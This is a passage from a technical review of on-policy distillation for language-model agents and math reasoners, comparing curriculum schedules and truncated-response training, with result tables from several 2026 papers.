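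Context length probably doesn't explain the rise in disagreement. The prompts include only the most recent steps, two in the evaluation settings. If training used the same window, the teacher's input is only slightly longer at turn 25 than at turn 5. In that case, the rise must come from the situations the agent has reached or from the kind of task still unfinished at turn 25.

Their remedy, TCOD, gradually increases the depth of the tasks. In the forward version, the student starts by playing only the first turn, and the limit rises by one turn every two updates. It reaches 30 turns after 58 of the 250 updates, so more than three quarters of training uses full-length tasks. In the backward version, the teacher's actions from a stored successful attempt bring the student close to the goal, and the student takes over earlier as training goes on.

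In *Dense Is Not Enough*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) later reran both versions with five random seeds. The table compares success rates on ALFWorld. The Qwen2.5 rows cover only tasks in familiar rooms, and the two experiments used different teachers for the Qwen3 students.

| Student | Experiment | Teacher | OPD | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Original | 85.7 | 65.7 | 81.4 | 77.9 |
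| Qwen2.5-3B | Re-run | 71.4 | 40.4 | 39.5 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Original | 39.6 | 0.3 | 24.1 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Re-run | 49.3 | 36.4 | 42.6 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 39.6 | 36.9 | 39.0 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Re-run | 49.3 | 42.8 | 51.7 | 43.5 |

The gains of 12 and 16 points for the Qwen2.5 student disappeared in the re-run, and the 1.7-billion-parameter student learned well from ordinary OPD instead of collapsing. A 30-turn horizon therefore doesn't always cause collapse. The forward schedule still helped both Qwen3 students on ALFWorld. In the shopping environment it lowered the smaller student's success by 2.2 points and raised the larger one's by 1.6.

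The backward schedule gives evidence about teacher error because it starts training on histories the teacher wrote. If unreliable targets were the main problem, it should have helped at least as much as the forward schedule, but in the re-run it was worse for both Qwen3 students. But it also gives the student less early practice at starting a task, which may have cancelled any benefit from better targets.

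### Choosing the turns to teach

Sun and colleagues tested their own method, LENS-OPD, which allocates supervision first by depth, then by turn and then by token. The depth limit rises at 0.5 to 1.5 times a fixed pace, depending on how far the student has closed the gap in its support for the teacher's preferred tokens at the current depth. Within each attempt, the method picks the turn with the highest KL and restores the environment to that point. The student then plays three turns with a one-sentence hint from the teacher and three without. If the teacher gives the hinted continuation a higher probability per token than the unhinted one, training teaches the student to act that way without the hint and puts more weight on tokens in the original turn where the student departed from the teacher's clear preference.

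In a preliminary test of 286 such points, KL was only weakly related to the benefit of a hint, and 37% of hints were useless or harmful. The turn with the highest KL was the most useful to correct in only a third of attempts. Large disagreement late in a task is therefore a poor guide to where teaching will help. But the test used the teacher's own probabilities to define benefit, so it can't detect histories where the teacher's preferences are wrong.

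| Success in % | ALFWorld | Shopping | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, OPD | 36.4 | 9.6 | 14.3 |
| 1.7B, LENS-OPD | 47.9 | 14.4 | 16.9 |
| 4B, OPD | 42.8 | 18.8 | 20.5 |
| 4B, LENS-OPD | 52.4 | 24.5 | 23.4 |

Replacing the adaptive pace with a fixed one lowered the smaller student's success rate from 44.6% to 37.7% in familiar rooms and from 51.3% to 40.9% in new ones. The two fixed-pace rates average 39.3%, below the 42.6% that TCOD's forward schedule reached without selecting turns or tokens. Either the later stages depend on the adaptive pace, or differences of this size partly reflect chance and the speed of the fixed schedule.

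### Cutting responses short

For mathematics, the simplest way to avoid unreliable late targets is to stop the student early. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained two Qwen3 base models with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The student stopped writing after a set number of tokens in training but could write up to 16,384 in tests. In the growing version, the training limit rose by 256 tokens at each of the 60 updates. MMLU-Pro, which the training problems didn't target, is a set of questions from many subjects.

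| Training length | 8B, AIME24 | 8B, MMLU-Pro | 8B, hours | 1.7B, AIME24 | 1.7B, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.2 | 26.5 | – | 0.2 | 9.1 |
| 256 | 30.8 | 58.9 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| 1,024 | 36.5 | 60.5 | 5.6 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| 2,048 | 39.2 | 61.3 | 9.8 | 7.3 | 12.0 |
| Growing | 44.0 | 66.1 | 53.0 | 10.6 | 39.4 |
| 16,384 | 44.2 | 66.5 | 148.3 | 10.0 | 41.3 |

Training on short responses gave most of the improvement on AIME24 with a small fraction of the compute, but training on full responses still gave better results for both students. For the larger student, raising the limit on response length during training matched the results of full-response training in about a third of the time.

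*Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* found no such loss for one of its two student-teacher pairs of 1.5-billion-parameter models. The student was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B in the first pair and OpenMath-1.5B in the second, and both pairs used a teacher from the JustRL family. Scores are averages over three sets of competition problems.

| Training length | First pair | Hours | Second pair | Hours |
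|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 53.3 | 5.3 | 74.1 | 5.2 |
| 3,840 | 55.0 | 10.2 | 73.9 | 10.4 |
| 7,680 | 55.1 | 18.1 | 73.7 | 20.0 |
| Growing | 55.1 | 10.1 | 73.5 | 10.0 |
| 15,360 | 54.8 | 29.7 | 73.0 | 39.6 |

The second pair scored slightly higher at each shorter length, though its scores span only 1.1 points. The first pair lost 1.5 points at the shortest length. Both results resemble the sweep by Liu, Lou and colleagues, in which training on 3,000 tokens gave nearly all of OPD's gain.

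Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More*, argue for stopping each response after a small fixed number of tokens. They suggest that a teacher given a long student history may return to completing text, as it learned to do in pre-training, and stop correcting the student. They report that stopping early worked better than using full responses across model sizes, families and tasks, most clearly when the teacher and student came from different families.

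Other methods let the length depend on the text. Prune-OPD gives all responses in a batch a shared limit and adjusts it using feedback from earlier updates. *Flash-OPD* (2026) ran Prune-OPD with an initial limit of 1,024 tokens. *Prefix-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured Prune-OPD speedups of 2.41 and 4.13 times in two settings, but found that the method often reduced accuracy. The paper's own method first generates short openings and completes only those on which the teacher and student share many of their most probable tokens. This generally preserved or improved accuracy, but it also shifted training towards text on which the models already agreed.

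### Why short responses can be enough

Using less computation explains part of the success. For the 8-billion-parameter student, training on 2,048 tokens reached 39.2% on AIME24 with less computation than the first ten updates of full OPD, which reached only 23.3%. But that can't explain why the 1.5-billion-parameter students lost so little when they saw the same problems for the same number of passes but received far fewer targets.

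Zhang, Yang and colleagues favour a second explanation, that the early tokens carry more of the training signal. In their runs, the reverse KL was concentrated near the start of the response, but in the pair of models measured in *Are Full Rollouts Necessary*, it rose over the course of the response. Training on short responses worked in both cases, so a higher reverse KL near the start can't be the general reason.

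Tests that train on one part of the response at a time give more direct evidence about teacher error. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary* used a tenth of each response and found that training on early and middle parts helped the student most, while training on late parts could leave it worse than before. This supports the idea that late targets mislead. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found a different pattern when they trained the 8-billion-parameter student on windows of 1,024 tokens. After 30 updates, the AIME24 scores were as follows:

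| Part of the response used | AIME24 |
|---|---|
| All tokens | 40.0 |
| First 1,024 | 34.8 |
| 1,024 to 2,047 | 16.0 |
| 2,048 to 3,071 | 15.8 |
| 3,072 to 4,095 | 22.5 |
| Last 1,024 | 23.8 |

The first window was the best by a wide margin, but the last came second and raised the student far above its initial 5.2%. Steadily worsening targets would not produce this order. The last window may have helped because it taught a base model how to finish a response and present an answer, which would depend little on the teacher's mathematical ability.

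Training a student on the start of a response may also improve the rest of it. In *Are Full Rollouts Necessary*, giving an untrained student the opening of a teacher's solution helped much less than training it on openings of the same relative length. After that training, giving the student the teacher's opening made no further difference. The training had evidently changed how the student reasoned throughout the response, which could make late targets redundant even if they were perfect.

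Longer responses do more harm when a method credits each token with all later signals, a problem that ordinary OPD avoids. The same paper assumes that the noise in the signals is independent and that its standard deviation grows in proportion to the token's position. In a response of 1,000 tokens, the typical error in the first token's total is then about 18 times the noise in the last signal. Because the growth in noise is assumed, the calculation only illustrates how errors would accumulate.

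A cleaner test of teacher error would compare training on short and full responses, first with an ordinary teacher and then with one adapted to continue student text. If full responses worked clearly better than short ones only with the adapted teacher, the ordinary teacher's unreliable targets late in the response probably made full responses less useful for training.

### The value of a late correction

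Li and colleagues tested the teacher's corrections to failed responses without training the student, so their results don't depend on how well the student learns. The table gives the success rates, in percent, by position in the response. The last column averages the gain within each response first, so it doesn't equal the difference between the two success-rate columns.

| Part of the response | Student retries | One teacher token | Teacher finishes | Gain from one token |
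|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 16.3 | 17.3 | 94.4 | +0.74 |
| Second | 15.3 | 15.8 | 94.9 | +0.58 |
| Third | 9.6 | 11.4 | 92.0 | +2.63 |
| Fourth | 7.3 | 8.0 | 90.8 | +0.05 |
| Last fifth | 4.7 | 6.0 | 74.8 | +2.56 |

Later histories were harder for both models to recover from, but the gain from a single teacher token showed no clear trend. The researchers compared responses and then problems, and no fifth differed reliably from the rest in both comparisons. With only ten problems, a real difference of a point or two could easily go undetected.

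The teacher's success rate here is much higher than the 29% in *Recovering Reliable Supervision*, although both experiments used the same teacher and versions of the same 1.7-billion-parameter student. Li and colleagues chose problems that the teacher had solved in all four attempts, which probably explains much of the difference. If accuracy after an error were 0.75, the accuracy predicted by the first-error model could never fall below 0.75, however long the response. The effect of length therefore depends heavily on how hard the problems are for the teacher.

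In their larger test of repeated replacements, Li and colleagues also stopped the teacher partway through the response and let the student finish alone. Accuracy rose by about 0.1 percentage points per replacement wherever the teacher stopped, so late replacements helped about as much as early ones. But the late ones followed text that the teacher had already corrected many times. The result therefore doesn't show that the teacher's late targets are equally good on uncorrected student text.

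### What the student misses

A student trained only on the beginnings of its responses gets no direct training on the late histories it will reach in use. If training stops at 1,536 of 15,360 tokens, the student has to generalize to the other nine tenths of the positions. ReOPD's decay with depth causes a milder form of the same problem.

Training on short responses sometimes fails to generalize to long ones. The 1.7-billion-parameter student of Zhang, Yang and colleagues scored 9.1% on MMLU-Pro before distillation and 1.5% after training with a 256-token limit. They suggest that it learned to start solutions better but became worse at continuing them. With the growing limit, which eventually exposed it to long responses, the student scored 39.4%.

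A student trained only on the beginnings of responses may never learn to end one. *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026) tested the method of Zhou and colleagues with training responses cut off at 100 tokens. Accuracy levelled off after about 50 updates and finished 6.6 points below ordinary on-policy distillation (OPD). Responses grew to about 20,000 tokens, twice as long as with OPD, and 57% reached the maximum length, compared with about 20% for OPD. Most training responses had been cut off before the student could learn when to end them. The paper's own method, STOPD, gives every position some chance of being included in training, and it finished within 0.7 points of OPD.

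Training on only the start of each attempt is even riskier when a task requires different behaviour at different stages. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary* reports a simulated control task in which the student had to steer around an obstacle and reach a target within 50 steps. Training on the first quarter of each attempt gave 93% success, but training on the first fifth gave 0%, because the student learned the initial direction but not how to get past the obstacle. Training on full attempts and training on a gradually increasing portion of each attempt both gave 100%.
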